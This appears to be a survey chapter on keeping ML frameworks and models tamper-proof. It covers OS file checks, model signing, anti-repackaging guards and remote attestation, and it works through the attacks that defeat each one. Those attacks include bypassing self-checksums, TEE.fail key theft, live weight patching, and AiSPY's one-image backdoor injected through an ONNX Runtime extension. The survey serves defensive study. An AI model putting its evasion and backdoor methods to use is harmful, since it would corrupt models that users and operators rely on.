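With fs-verity, the kernel repeats the check whenever it reads a block from disk, and nobody can open a protected file for writing. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, users can still rename or delete such a file. An intruder who owns the folder can therefore replace the protected library with an unprotected one. Since fs-verity does not make the kernel reject the new file, something else has to require the file to be protected and validly signed.

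### Checks by the operating system

A program can check its own files only once it is running. The operating system can check a file before any code in it runs, and an intruder with user-level access normally cannot edit the operating system.

On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check a file when a program opens or executes it. In appraisal mode, IMA compares the file with a reference hash or signature stored with it and denies access if they do not match. An administrator sets a policy for which files IMA appraises and whether it requires signatures. The default appraisal policy in the Linux kernel documentation (2008) covers all files owned by root, the administrator account.

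This default is a poor match for many machine learning installations. A user-level intruder usually cannot edit root's files. The files the intruder can edit, such as a copy of PyTorch in a developer's personal folder, belong to the user, so the default policy does not cover them. Installing the framework as root brings it under the policy and makes it harder to change, but Python may still load a file from elsewhere on its search path.

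IMA can also record hashes without enforcing them, a mode it calls measurement, so that another machine can check them later. In the discussion of Salaün's proposal, the IMA developer Roberto Sassu described a gap in how this mode handles scripts. An attacker can open a script for writing before the interpreter queries the kernel about it, wait until IMA has recorded the genuine hash, and then change the contents. The interpreter then reads the altered script, while the record still shows the genuine hash. Sassu expected one additional kernel check to be enough to report this.

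A related Linux feature, dm-verity, uses the same kind of hash tree as fs-verity for an entire read-only section of a disk. It suits devices with a fixed software image, such as a camera that runs one framework and one model, better than research computers where people install packages every day. The kernel developers recommend fs-verity for files that users need to update separately.

On Windows, administrators can use App Control for Business to restrict which programs and libraries may run, for example to those with approved signatures. Macs have a protection called library validation. Apple's *Disable Library Validation Entitlement* says that a program with this protection can only load libraries signed by Apple or by the program's own development team. Apple turns it on by default for programs that use its "hardened runtime", a set of restrictions against tampering.

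Library validation is difficult to use with Python because Python users load libraries from hundreds of developers. According to the Python documentation for macOS, the Python Software Foundation signs its installers and their contents. But PyTorch's libraries come from a different team, so library validation would block them. A 2022 printout in Apple Developer Forums' *Reply to library load disallowed by system policy* shows that the official Python 3.10 had library validation turned off.

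The same printout shows that Python 3.10 accepted environment variables that influence which libraries a Mac program loads. The maintainer Ned Deily (2020) had promised this setting for future installers after a user reported that the variables no longer worked. With both settings, macOS will not stop an intruder from using such a variable to load a foreign library into Python. A company that sells a Mac app with Python bundled in it can prevent this by signing every library with the company's own identity and leaving validation on.

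### Why Python files often escape

When Python runs a script, the operating system detects a permitted program reading a text file, but cannot determine whether Python will execute the text or analyse it. An IMA policy could require signatures on every file that a certain user reads, but that would include the user's photographs and price tables. The interpreter can distinguish the files it will run as code, so it has to request a check from the operating system or check those files itself.

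On Windows, PowerShell checks each script with App Control, but many versions of Python do not. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business*, an administrator who permits such a version "implicitly" permits every script it runs. Even an interpreter that does check has to enforce the result itself. App Control may log a script as blocked although the interpreter ran it, and when a script fails the check, PowerShell still runs it, but with reduced rights.

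Linux gained a similar check in version 6.14, merged in 2025, according to the history log of the feature's documentation (2025). An interpreter passes an open file to the kernel, which returns whether it would allow that file to run as a program. The answer depends on file permissions, restrictions on the disk, and IMA if the administrator uses it. Two settings determine whether the interpreter should refuse files that the kernel would not run and whether it should refuse commands that someone types in or sends from another program.

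Both settings are off by default. The Linux kernel documentation recommends that interpreters run the check anyway and ignore the result, so that administrators can see in their logs what would fail before they turn enforcement on. *Script execution control* (Salaün, 2024) lists the work that remained outside the kernel. The C library has to check the libraries it loads, and interpreters have to check each script and everything it imports. Python had only a proof of concept at that time, but CLIP OS, a security-focused Linux distribution, had used an earlier form of the idea for more than a decade, with modified versions of Python and other interpreters.

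Some code has no file to check, such as a line that a user gives Python on the command line or text that another program sends it. Nobody can reliably tell where such code came from. Salaün proposes forbidding these uses on secure systems. That is feasible on a server that only makes forecasts, but it would get in the way of a researcher who tries out commands all day.

Python's own hooks can do part of a runtime signature check. A hook on `io.open_code` can verify source files, and once it is set, Python code has no official way to replace it. By default, no hook is set and the function opens files without verifying them. The `io.open_code` hook also doesn't cover code that a program builds from text while running. Python reports that code through separate audit hooks, which receive events such as importing a module, compiling text or loading a compiled library. An audit hook can log an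 event or stop the program.

Dower describes the audit hooks as a detection tool and explicitly not a sandbox (a closed environment that keeps code from doing harm). A program can still insert a module directly into Python's table of loaded modules without triggering an event. The new functions have little effect on speed when no hook is attached. In most benchmarks, Python ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower with them than without them.

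These hooks protect only the copy of Python that has them. An intruder who can start an ordinary copy avoids them, so the operating system must also refuse to run unapproved interpreters. Heimes (2020) planned a restricted version of Python that would reject code from the command line and limit the folders from which programs can import modules. Its prototype was modeled on IMA appraisal.

Python programs load PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime through Python's normal import system. In a standard installation, that system verifies no signatures, so `import torch` executes whatever code Python finds under that name. Python packages do install a list of their files with hashes, called `RECORD`, but Python does not check it during an import. The list is also normally unsigned, so an intruder who edits a file can update the list to match. A framework could check its files in its own start-up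 code, but by then Python would already have run the `.pth` files and part of the framework.

### Which attackers each check stops

The table's answers for intruders depend on where the check runs. For system checks, the answers hold if the administrator has set each check to require valid signatures and has made no exceptions for the framework.

| Check | User-level intruder | Administrator-level intruder |
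|---|---|---|
| Self-check by the framework | Catches edits to listed files, unless the intruder also changes the check | Same weakness, with more ways to exploit it |
| IMA appraisal | Stops changes to the files that the policy covers | Can run other code in ways that the policy does not cover |
| fs-verity, with a rule that rejects unprotected files | Stops both edits and replacements | Can add a key of their own to the kernel's trusted keys |
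| dm-verity | Stops any change to the protected part of the disk | Can make Python load code from somewhere else |
| Windows App Control | Stops unapproved libraries, but not edits to Python source | Can usually change the policy |
| Apple's library validation | Stops libraries from other teams, but not edits to Python source | Can replace the program with one that has no such protection |

These checks all detect changes made to a download after signing, provided the user has the genuine public key, but none stops a supplier-side attacker who alters the framework before the developer signs it. A device owner can also turn off or alter the check, because they control the machine that runs it. If the owner passes on a modified copy, the check may still protect other people, but only if their devices require the original developer's signature, because a repackaged Android app has a valid signature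 from the attacker's own key.

The main benefit, shown in the middle column, is that the operating system can stop malware with a user's rights from changing a framework. Such malware is a realistic threat to a developer's computer. To protect Python source this way, someone has to install the framework where the user cannot write, control Python's search path, and sign everything on that path.

### Signed models on unsigned frameworks

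Developers can already sign models with ready-made tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The file format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of files with their hashes and one signature over the list, much like the procedure for a framework. The list can include weights, configuration files and datasets.

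Google (2025) says that code signing inspired the method. Developers can sign with Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to a login identity, so they do not have to look after a private key for years. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained the model. If a tampered library had rearranged the initial weights, as in Grosse and colleagues' attack, the developer would unknowingly sign the damaged model, and it would pass every later check.

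A model signature also covers only the model file, and an attacker can change a prediction without changing that file. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack that inserts extra operations into a finished model so that it misbehaves when a certain trigger appears in the input. A signature check would detect this attack because it changes the model file. The check would not detect Sang and colleagues' attack on image preparation, which the review also discusses, because that attack leaves the model file unchanged. Sharif, in a draft for an internet standard, points out that Sigstore signs stored model files but not what a model returns, and proposes a separate signature for each output.

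OpenSSF's tool is available as a command and as a Python library, so a program can verify a model whenever it loads one. If the library runs in the same Python environment as the framework, an intruder who can edit the framework can also edit the library and make it approve any model.

An organisation could put the framework and the model on one signed list, and have the operating system or a separate, protected program check both. Large models take longer to check. A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which one core would hash in 93 seconds at the speed assumed above. Sixteen cores would need about 6 seconds if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

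## Removing a check, and moving it out of the attacker's reach

An intruder can defeat a framework's check of its own files by rewriting the check so that it always passes, or by giving it a clean copy of a file to hash while the computer runs an altered one. A model-signing library installed beside the framework has the same weakness. Obfuscation can help developers make the check harder to find and remove. They can also run the check on a server or a piece of hardware that the intruder does not control.

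### Phone apps that refused a changed model

The most direct field evidence that such checks stop attacks comes from *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021). The operations that this attack inserts into a finished model form a second, small network, which receives the same image as the original and estimates the probability $g$ that the trigger, such as a particular sticker, is in view. The altered model then has to choose between two answers. Model files have no "if" statement, so Li and colleagues built one from ordinary neural-network operations, in essence

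$$m = \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g - 0.5)), \qquad \text{output} = m\,t + (1-m)\,y,$$

where $y$ is the original model's answer and $t$ is the attacker's. If $g$ is 0.2, ReLU returns zero, so $m = 0$ and the user gets the normal answer. If $g$ is 0.9, $m = 1$ and the user gets the attacker's.

Thirty volunteers took photographs with and without triggers. The small network recognised 89.3% of the triggers that were warning icons on a phone screen, 73.2% of the face masks, and 58.1% of the handwritten letters. Adding the icon detector to five well-known image classifiers lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and delayed each prediction by less than 2 milliseconds.

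Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 Android apps and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite model. An automatic tool unpacked each app, replaced the model with an altered one and repackaged the app. This succeeded for 54 apps (46.6%), meaning the app still ran normally without crashing. Twenty-one of these had more than 100,000 downloads, and one, a payment app, had more than 100 million. The researchers showed wrong results in three apps, including a traffic-sign reader that misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign. They also submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners, and none flagged them.

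The tool failed with the other 62 apps for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app had a protection against repackaging | 34 |
| The tool could not decode the model | 18 |
| The model did not take colour images as input | 8 |
| The model used an unsupported number format | 2 |

Li and colleagues expect that an attacker could fix the last three problems by extending the tool. They call anti-repackaging "the only valid technique we found in the apps" against their procedure. If the other 28 apps failed before repackaging mattered, anti-repackaging stopped 34 of the remaining 88, or 39%.

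Their example of such a protection is an app that compares its package's signature with the developer's and crashes if the two differ. They do not report how many of the 34 apps worked this way. They also advise developers to check the model file's signature at run time, but did not test this separately.

The attack changed models rather than frameworks, but the result should also apply to a framework library inside a phone app, because changing any file in the package forces the attacker to re-sign the package with another key. A package signature check therefore catches an altered library as well as an altered model. There is no equivalent check on a server where an intruder edits PyTorch in place, because the intruder doesn't have to repackage anything.

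More importantly, nobody tried to defeat the 34 protections. When the tool failed on an app, it moved on to the next, as an attacker might if they wanted to alter as many apps as possible and did not care which. Li and colleagues add that an attacker could still reach the models in protected apps in other ways, such as while the apps download them.

### Defeating the checks on purpose

Merlo, Ruggia and colleagues (2020), in *You Shall not Repackage! Demystifying Anti-Repackaging on Android*, did set out to defeat such protections. They examined six published schemes that make an app fail after repackaging. The more recent ones hide their checks inside the app's ordinary decisions. Suppose the original app contains this line:

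```
if v == 7: show_score()
```

The protected app contains, in simplified form:

```
if hash(v) == H: run(decrypt(block, key = v))
```

`H` is the hash of 7, and the encrypted block contains both `show_score()` and a tamper check. The number 7 no longer appears in the app, so someone who only reads the files does not have the key. Deleting the block would also remove `show_score()`, which the app needs. When `v` is 7 in normal use, the app decrypts the block, runs the check and crashes if the check finds a change.

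This works well only if the number is hard to guess. A Java int has about 4.3 billion possible values, but most of the constants that apps compare against lie between −1,024 and 1,024. An attacker can try all 2,049 almost instantly.

| Scheme | Apps in the designers' own test | Added run time | Weakness according to Merlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted app code | 749, of which 312 could use it | 440% on average | The app contains the key |
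| SSN | 600 | 6.4% to 12.4% | Every check looks at the same thing, the signer's public key |
| AppIS | 8 | 2% to 140% | The checks follow a recognisable pattern |
| SDC | 20,000 | under 4% | The key is in memory whenever a protected block runs |
| BombDroid | 963 | under 2.7% | Only 9.3% of the checks ran in tests, so an attacker can ignore most of them |
| NRP | 100, of which 47 worked | 1.4% to 10.4% | Every check reads the same part of one file |

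Merlo and colleagues judge that an attacker can bypass all six. For the first five, their arguments are plausible but rest on the published descriptions rather than experiments, because the designers supplied neither their code nor a protected app.

The code for NRP was public, so Merlo and colleagues could attack it in practice. They applied NRP to Antimine, an open-source minesweeper game, and it inserted 315 checks. They disabled all 315 and built a working repackaged copy. Each check read the first 100 bytes of the app's main code file. Those bytes include a hash of the file's contents, so a check could also detect changes outside the bytes it read. But because all the checks read the same bytes, the attackers could satisfy every one by giving it an unaltered copy of the file to read.

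They also found a fault that could harm honest users. NRP calculated the expected value in Java and the actual value in C, and its Java and C code interpreted some bytes differently. The check failed on files containing those bytes, even if nobody had changed the app.

The study shows that a person can remove hundreds of checks if they are all alike. It does not show how much work this usually takes, because it does not report how long the attack took, and a small game with public source code is an easy target. The result is compatible with the 34 failures in *DeepPayload*, because a check can stop a tool that was not built to look for it and still fail against someone willing to study one particular app.

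Merlo and colleagues recommend using several kinds of checks, putting more of them in compiled code, adding decoys whose removal triggers the real checks, and combining checks on the phone with checks on a server. They also proposed a scheme, *ARMAND* (2020), that uses several patterns and runs its tamper detection in compiled code.

### Guards that check one another

The idea of using many checks instead of one predates Android. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) first describes a program that asks for a registration number. However elaborate the calculation that checks the number, it usually ends with one instruction that jumps to "accept" or "reject", and an attacker needs to change only that instruction. A signature check that ends in a single yes-or-no decision has the same weakness.

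Chang and Atallah therefore spread small pieces of code, called guards, throughout the program. One kind computes a checksum of another piece of code while the program runs. Suppose three numbers in the guarded code are 12, 7 and 30. The guard stores their sum, 49. If an attacker changes the 7 to 9, the sum becomes 51, and the guard adds the difference, 2, to a memory address that the program needs. The program crashes some time later, far from the guard. If the code is unchanged, the guard adds zero. The guard never makes a yes-or-no decision, so the attacker has no single jump to reverse.

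The paper's example guard uses a plain sum like this one. Such a sum would miss a second edit that cancels the first, such as changing the 30 to 28, so a real guard needs a stronger function.

Another kind of guard repairs code by overwriting it with a clean copy just before it runs. In one example from the paper, one guard repairs a sensitive piece of code and two others verify it afterwards. A fourth guard repairs one of the two verifying guards. If the developer arranges the guards so that each one protects every other, directly or through other guards, an attacker has to disable all of them at the same time.

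Chang and Atallah measured the overhead of guards on three Windows programs. They placed the guards at random and compared guards that run only once with guards that run every time the program reaches them.

| Program | Guards installed | Guards that ran | Slowdown, each guard once | Slowdown, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | 25 | 13 | 4.1% | 21.7% |
| Disassembler | 70 | 50 | 4.9% | 32.2% |
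| Video converter | 136 | 12 | 0.7% | 5.7% |

A machine learning framework repeats its inner loops millions of times, so a developer would have to keep guards out of them or let each guard run only once. A guard that runs once does not detect later changes in memory. The third column also shows the problem that Merlo and colleagues found in BombDroid. Only 12 of the video converter's 136 guards ran in a typical session, so an attacker who needs the altered program to work only in typical sessions could leave the other 124 in place.

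Chang and Atallah did not have anyone attack a guarded program. They had a commercial interest in the technique because they worked with Arxan Technologies, a company that had licensed it. Their stated aim is the modest one of "rais[ing] the bar" for long enough that a developer can sell a new product before someone cracks it. An organisation that runs a forecasting model for years needs protection for longer.

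### How obfuscation and checks support each other

Guards depend on obfuscation because, if they all looked alike, an attacker could use a script to find their pattern and remove them. Chang and Atallah's system therefore varies the appearance of each guard, and they suggest mixing guard code with dummy instructions and with the program's own code. The obfuscation only has to make guard code hard to separate from the rest of the program, not conceal what the whole program does. This is easier than hiding a matrix multiplication whose source code is public.

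The checks help the obfuscation in return, because people often modify a program to study it. To attach a debugger to an Android app, for instance, an attacker normally has to change a setting inside the package and repackage it, and Merlo and colleagues note that this alone can set off the checks. Dynamic instrumentation avoids this by leaving the package unchanged, but the tools often require the attacker to unlock the phone's operating system first.

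Combining obfuscation with guards takes care. A guard needs the expected hash of the finished machine code, which exists only after compilation, so tools insert a placeholder and fill in the hash at the end. *VirtSC* (2019) points out that obfuscating the program after this step changes the bytes and can make the guards falsely report tampering. The obfuscator also has to leave the placeholders untouched. A developer may end up with no obfuscation on the overlapping guards and their stored hashes, which need it most.

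Even when obfuscated, a self-check has to read the program's own code as data, which ordinary programs rarely do. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues, in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, describe an attack that uses this by running the program and following the flow of information to identify the self-checking code, whatever that code looks like.

*N-Version Obfuscation* (2015) estimates that the attacker's total effort grows in proportion to the number of machines if each customer's copy has its own interlocking self-checks.

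Guards protect an open-source framework less than they protect a private program, because an attacker can replace a guarded or obfuscated library with one built from the public source. To prevent this, an app's developer could put guards in the app's own compiled code to verify the framework library. In a Python program, an attacker can delete any check written in Python, so the guards would have to be in a compiled part that the program cannot run without.

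### A clean copy for the check to read

Even a perfect network of hidden guards relies on an assumption about the computer. When a guard reads the bytes at some memory address, they have to be the same bytes that the processor executes from that address. Writing $D(x)$ for what a program gets when it reads address $x$ as data, and $I(x)$ for what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from there, every self-check assumes

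$$D(x) = I(x).$$

*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) showed that an attacker who controls the operating system can break the assumption that the code a guard reads is the code the processor executes. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory locations using tables that the operating system maintains. For speed, many processors keep separate records of recent translations for instructions and for data. Wurster and colleagues modified the operating system so that fetching instructions and reading data at the same virtual address led to different copies of the program. The processor executed the altered copy, while the guards read the original and detected no change.

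The attacker does not have to find any of the guards, so hiding them does not help. One modified operating system works against every program that checks itself in this way. An emulator can do the same, but it slows the program down considerably. The modification by Wurster and colleagues added only six instructions each time an UltraSparc processor looked up a new address for reading code, and the slowdown was negligible.

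They tested the attack on UltraSparc and 32-bit PC processors, but did not consider their methods practical on PowerPC, AMD64 or ARM. Their follow-up, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), extended the attack to those three. Most of today's PCs and phones use AMD64 or ARM processors.

An administrator-level intruder can use this method on a server, and a device owner can use it on their own machine, but a user-level intruder cannot. Someone who repackages an app for others gains little from it and still has to remove the guards, because the copy will run on ordinary operating systems, where the guards read the same altered code that the processor runs.

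Wurster and colleagues mention checks on a program's intermediate results as one alternative that their attack does not affect. For instance, a framework could occasionally multiply two known matrices and compare the product with the correct one. But a hijacker can make the alteration take effect only on particular inputs, and the test would pass.

Another defence followed within months. *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2005) announces a paper by Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger that strengthens self-checks with self-modifying code. The program overwrites one of its own instructions and then runs it. On a normal computer, the new instruction takes effect. If the operating system keeps separate copies of the code for reading and running, the new instruction can end up in the copy for reading while the processor still executes the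 old one, and the program can detect the difference.

In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) add a time limit to the check. Their routine reads the program's code as numbers and combines them into a checksum, changing its own arithmetic as it goes. On PC processors, two bits in an instruction determine whether it adds, subtracts, applies exclusive or, or compares. After each step, the routine flips these bits according to the sign and parity of the latest result, so each operation depends on everything read so far. An attacker who imitates the routine must track every change, and the program checks whether the calculation took the expected time.

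The timing is the difficult part. In its simplest form, the routine ran about 7.9 times slower than ordinary code that gives the same results. Based on that measurement alone, an imitation would finish early, and an attacker could make it wait. Morse and Kozsik substantially reduced the slowdown by spreading the changes over a longer stretch of code and two pages of memory. The routine also needs memory that is both writable and executable, which many systems restrict.

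They state that their method does not detect injected code that leaves the checked bytes intact, or a change that the attacker undoes before the next check. The method also needs a clock that the attacker does not control, because an attacker who controls it can record the times from a genuine run and replay them. If the attacker controls the operating system, the program needs a time source outside the machine.

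*SAGE* (2022) applies similar ideas to graphics processors, where frameworks do most of their arithmetic. Its checksum routine reads its own code in pseudo-random order and rewrites its instructions based on the current checksum. An attacker who runs an altered copy and keeps a clean one for the checksum to read has to update both at every step, which slows each pass.

### Asking a server

If a self-check needs a clock on another machine, the developer may as well put the decision there too. Google's SafetyNet, later replaced by the Play Integrity service, did this for Android apps. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes the steps. The app's own server sends the phone a single-use random number. The app passes the number to Google's software on the phone, which examines the device and sends its findings to Google. Google returns a signed report to the app, which forwards it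 to the app's server, and the server verifies Google's signature.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report from an untouched phone. A modified app can skip the request or discard the report, but it cannot sign a favourable one. The server can then refuse to deal with the app.

That refusal matters only if the app needs the server, as a banking app does. A camera app that runs TensorFlow Lite on the phone can work offline, so an attacker can delete the request and lose nothing. To make such an app depend on the server, the developer could keep part of the calculation there or deliver the model only after a valid report. The three unbroken programs in the Aspire challenge also relied on a server.

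Developers also have to use the service correctly. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) describes an earlier study, SafetyNOT, which collected 163,773 apps and found the word "safetynet" in the code of 19,834. The researchers ran those apps and identified 62 that contained calls to the service, none of which implemented the checks correctly. They may have missed others, because running an app does not reach all of its code. The finding still suggests that a sound service can give little protection in practice.

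Google's answer is also only as reliable as the information from the phone. *Vronicle* (2021) explains that people could deceive SafetyNet because its checks ran inside the operating system, which a device owner can modify. Google then moved the check again, into hardware that the owner does not control, by adding checks backed by TrustZone, a protected area of ARM processors. The tool that had deceived the older version no longer worked.

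### Hardware that reports what a computer runs

A server or PC can use hardware in a similar way through measured boot. Each piece of software that starts the computer hashes the next piece before handing over to it, and sends the hash to a security chip. The chip does not let software write a value of its choice. It can only combine the old value with the new hash:

$$r_i = H\bigl(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(f_i)\bigr),$$

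where $r_i$ is the value after component $f_i$ and $\|$ means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. If an intruder has altered the kernel, the program that loads the kernel has already recorded the altered hash by the time the kernel runs. The kernel can add more hashes, but to get back to the expected value it would have to defeat the hash function.

Measured boot does not stop anything by itself. In remote attestation, another machine sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with $r$, using a key that never leaves the chip. The computer also sends the list of individual hashes. The other machine recalculates $r$ from the list, confirms that it matches the signed value, and compares each hash with those of approved software. If a check fails, it can withhold the customer data or the key that decrypts the model.

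The list can include the framework's files if the operating system records them, as IMA does in its measurement mode. An intruder with administrator access can then no longer hide a replaced PyTorch library by editing the verifier, because the verifier is on another machine. As with a signed list, the organisation has to renew the approved hashes after every update.

Confidential computing reduces the software on that list. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts its memory, and blocks access by the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It can also sign a statement of what it loaded there. A company can run its framework and model in a TEE on a rented server and send its data only after checking the statement. Even the cloud provider's administrators should be unable to read or change the calculation. Intel and AMD offer TEEs that hold a whole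 virtual machine, and Nvidia's version for graphics processors relies on one of these.

### Devices that fit under a memory chip

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and has access to everything that passes between them.

A team at KU Leuven built one for less than 50 euros to carry out Battering RAM. KU Leuven reports that the team extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers, and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but the fixes did not stop Battering RAM. A separate group developed the second attack, WireTap. Battering RAM and WireTap both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

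The third attack, TEE.fail, came out in October 2025 and works on the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected products. The parts for the attack cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel and that the attack takes three minutes.

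TEE.fail exploits the processors' memory encryption, which is deterministic: the same data written to the same address always looks the same in encrypted form (The Hacker News, 2025). If a secret calculation repeatedly writes one of 16 possible values to one address, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of all 16 can look up every later value without knowing the encryption key. The researchers used this kind of lookup to recover the keys a processor uses to sign its statements.

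A stolen signing key is more useful to someone hijacking a framework than the ability to read memory. With the key, an attacker can run an altered copy of PyTorch on an ordinary computer without a TEE, and sign a statement that the approved version is running inside one. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's system, letting an attacker run AI workloads without the promised protection.

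Each Intel processor has its own key, so stealing a key exposes the identity of only one machine. But Keysight (2025) points out that the customer's software cannot detect whether a signature was made with a stolen key. If the software accepts a statement from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker with one stolen key can deceive it about a server anywhere in the world.

According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable for a company worried about malware, since an intruder who breaks in over the internet cannot install a circuit board. It is much less helpful to a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the people in the data centre. Intel adds that a server's operator can demonstrate the "physical protection" of its machines by proving during attestation which ones it controls.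 A customer who accepts only those machines is safe from keys stolen elsewhere, but still has to trust the operator's locks and staff.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is a deployed machine learning service that uses attestation on a large scale. It handles requests from iPhones and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. According to Apple's description at launch, the servers use Apple's own chips and run only code that Apple has signed, and the same kind of integrity protection covers the models. Apple publishes the hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. If an intruder altered the framework on a server, the software would not match the log, and the device would not send requests to that server.

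Apple's design also addresses physical attacks. Apple said it photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so someone who has tampered with one server cannot easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

Apple can do this because it makes the chips, the operating system, the framework and the devices that send the requests. A research group that installs new Python packages every week could attest its servers too, but the hashes would be useful only if someone approved every package first.

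## Attacks that leave the checked files unchanged

Remote attestation, like the simpler checks, relies on hashes that the computer takes when it loads a file. The program then works with copies in memory, where it also creates data and code that nobody has signed. An intruder can alter any of this without changing the signed files on disk. This remains possible for as long as the program runs, whereas the gap between checking a file and using it closes once the program has loaded.

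### Changing a running model

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) built malware that changes a model's weights in the memory of a running TensorFlow program, on both Windows and Linux. The attacker needs administrator rights and must already know the weights, for example from another copy of the same product. The malware searches the program's memory for them and overwrites a few. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and otherwise behaves almost as before.

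Sending the victim's machine a whole new model could alert an intrusion detection system, so Costales and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would work. They added examples with the trigger and a false label to the training data, calculated which weights had the largest gradients on this mixture, and retrained only those weights.

| Model | Weights changed | Accuracy on normal inputs, before and after | Attacker's answer on triggered inputs, before and after |
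|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious PDFs | 10 of 107,400 | 96.5%, 95.5% | 54.1%, 93.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 200 of 3.3 million | 99.2%, 98.4% | 8.9%, 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 of 45.9 million | 95.0%, 92.2% | 9.9%, 92.8% |
| Steering angle of a car | 10 in each layer | 98.1%, 98.6% | 33.2%, 99.7% |

The patch for the PDF detector is 40 bytes long. Even before the patch, the detector gave the attacker's answer for about half of the triggered files, because half of the test files were harmless. With 1% of the training data, the researchers could compute patches that met their criteria (over 90% success and at most five points of lost accuracy) for three of the four models. The patch for the PDF detector narrowly missed the criteria.

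An intruder with administrator rights could also edit the model file and turn off whatever checks it, but patching memory is harder to discover afterwards because the change disappears when the program restarts. A measured-boot record would also look correct, since it contains only hashes taken at loading. Costales and colleagues point out that making the weights read-only helps little, because the program has to write them into memory first and code inside the program can lift the restriction. A trusted execution environment would not stop an intruder who has administrator rights inside the protected virtual machine.

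### An extension that watches the training

AiSPY, the malicious extension that Rahaman and colleagues built, doesn't need administrator rights or have to search memory, because the framework gives it access to the numbers.

Before ONNX Runtime trains a model, it turns the calculation into a graph of operations and lets registered extensions rewrite that graph to make it faster. The graph exposes the gradients as named outputs, so an extension can find and change them before the framework uses them to adjust the weights. AiSPY is one such extension, written in C++. It reads every batch of training data and acts only when it recognises something in the data. The training script, the model file and ONNX Runtime's own files stay unchanged.

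Its main attack plants a backdoor in an image classifier. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone adds photographs with a trigger and a false label to the training data, and the model learns to associate the two. According to Rahaman and colleagues, these photographs must usually make up 5% to 10% of the data, far more than most attackers can contribute to a public dataset. With AiSPY's help, an accomplice has to contribute only one photograph.

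The accomplice starts with a photograph $X_b$ that contains the trigger, and adds a faint second pattern, $c$, that only AiSPY looks for:

$$X^{\text{poison}} = X_b + \alpha c.$$

The pattern is a list of positive and negative numbers that average zero, and both parties generate it from the same secret seed. AiSPY multiplies each pixel by the matching number in $c$, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squares of $c$:

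$$\rho(X) = \frac{\langle X, c \rangle}{\|c\|^2}.$$

If an image has four pixels, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the pattern is 1, −1, 1, −1, the products add up to 0, so $\rho = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the marked image is 0.45, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.55. The products now add up to 0.2, so $\rho = 0.2/4 = 0.05$. A real photograph has thousands of pixel values, so the score persists even if training changes some of them.

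When AiSPY finds the marked photograph, it subtracts the faint pattern so that the model learns the visible trigger instead. It then inserts the photograph into the next 200 batches and multiplies the gradient on those batches by five. That factor keeps the gradients within the range of normal batches, so they don't stand out.

The table shows how often the trigger controlled the model's output after training with a single poisoned photograph. Rahaman and colleagues tried two known triggers, a white square and a warping of the image too slight for people to see.

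| Dataset | Square, without AiSPY | Square, with AiSPY | Warping, without AiSPY | Warping, with AiSPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues summarise this as over 97% on all three datasets, but only the CIFAR-10 results are that high. SPECTRE and TED, two tools that search training data for poisoned examples, found at least 96% of the poisoned examples in CIFAR-10 when these made up 2.5% of the data, but missed the single photograph every time.

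Rahaman and colleagues' explanation of the method overstates one photograph's share of the training data. They put it at 0.02%, which 200 repetitions and a factor of five would raise to an effective 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% and the effective share is 2%. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images, the effective share is less than 0.1%. AiSPY can choose the number of repetitions itself, so the experiments may have used more than the stated 200, which would make the attack less efficient than the description suggests.

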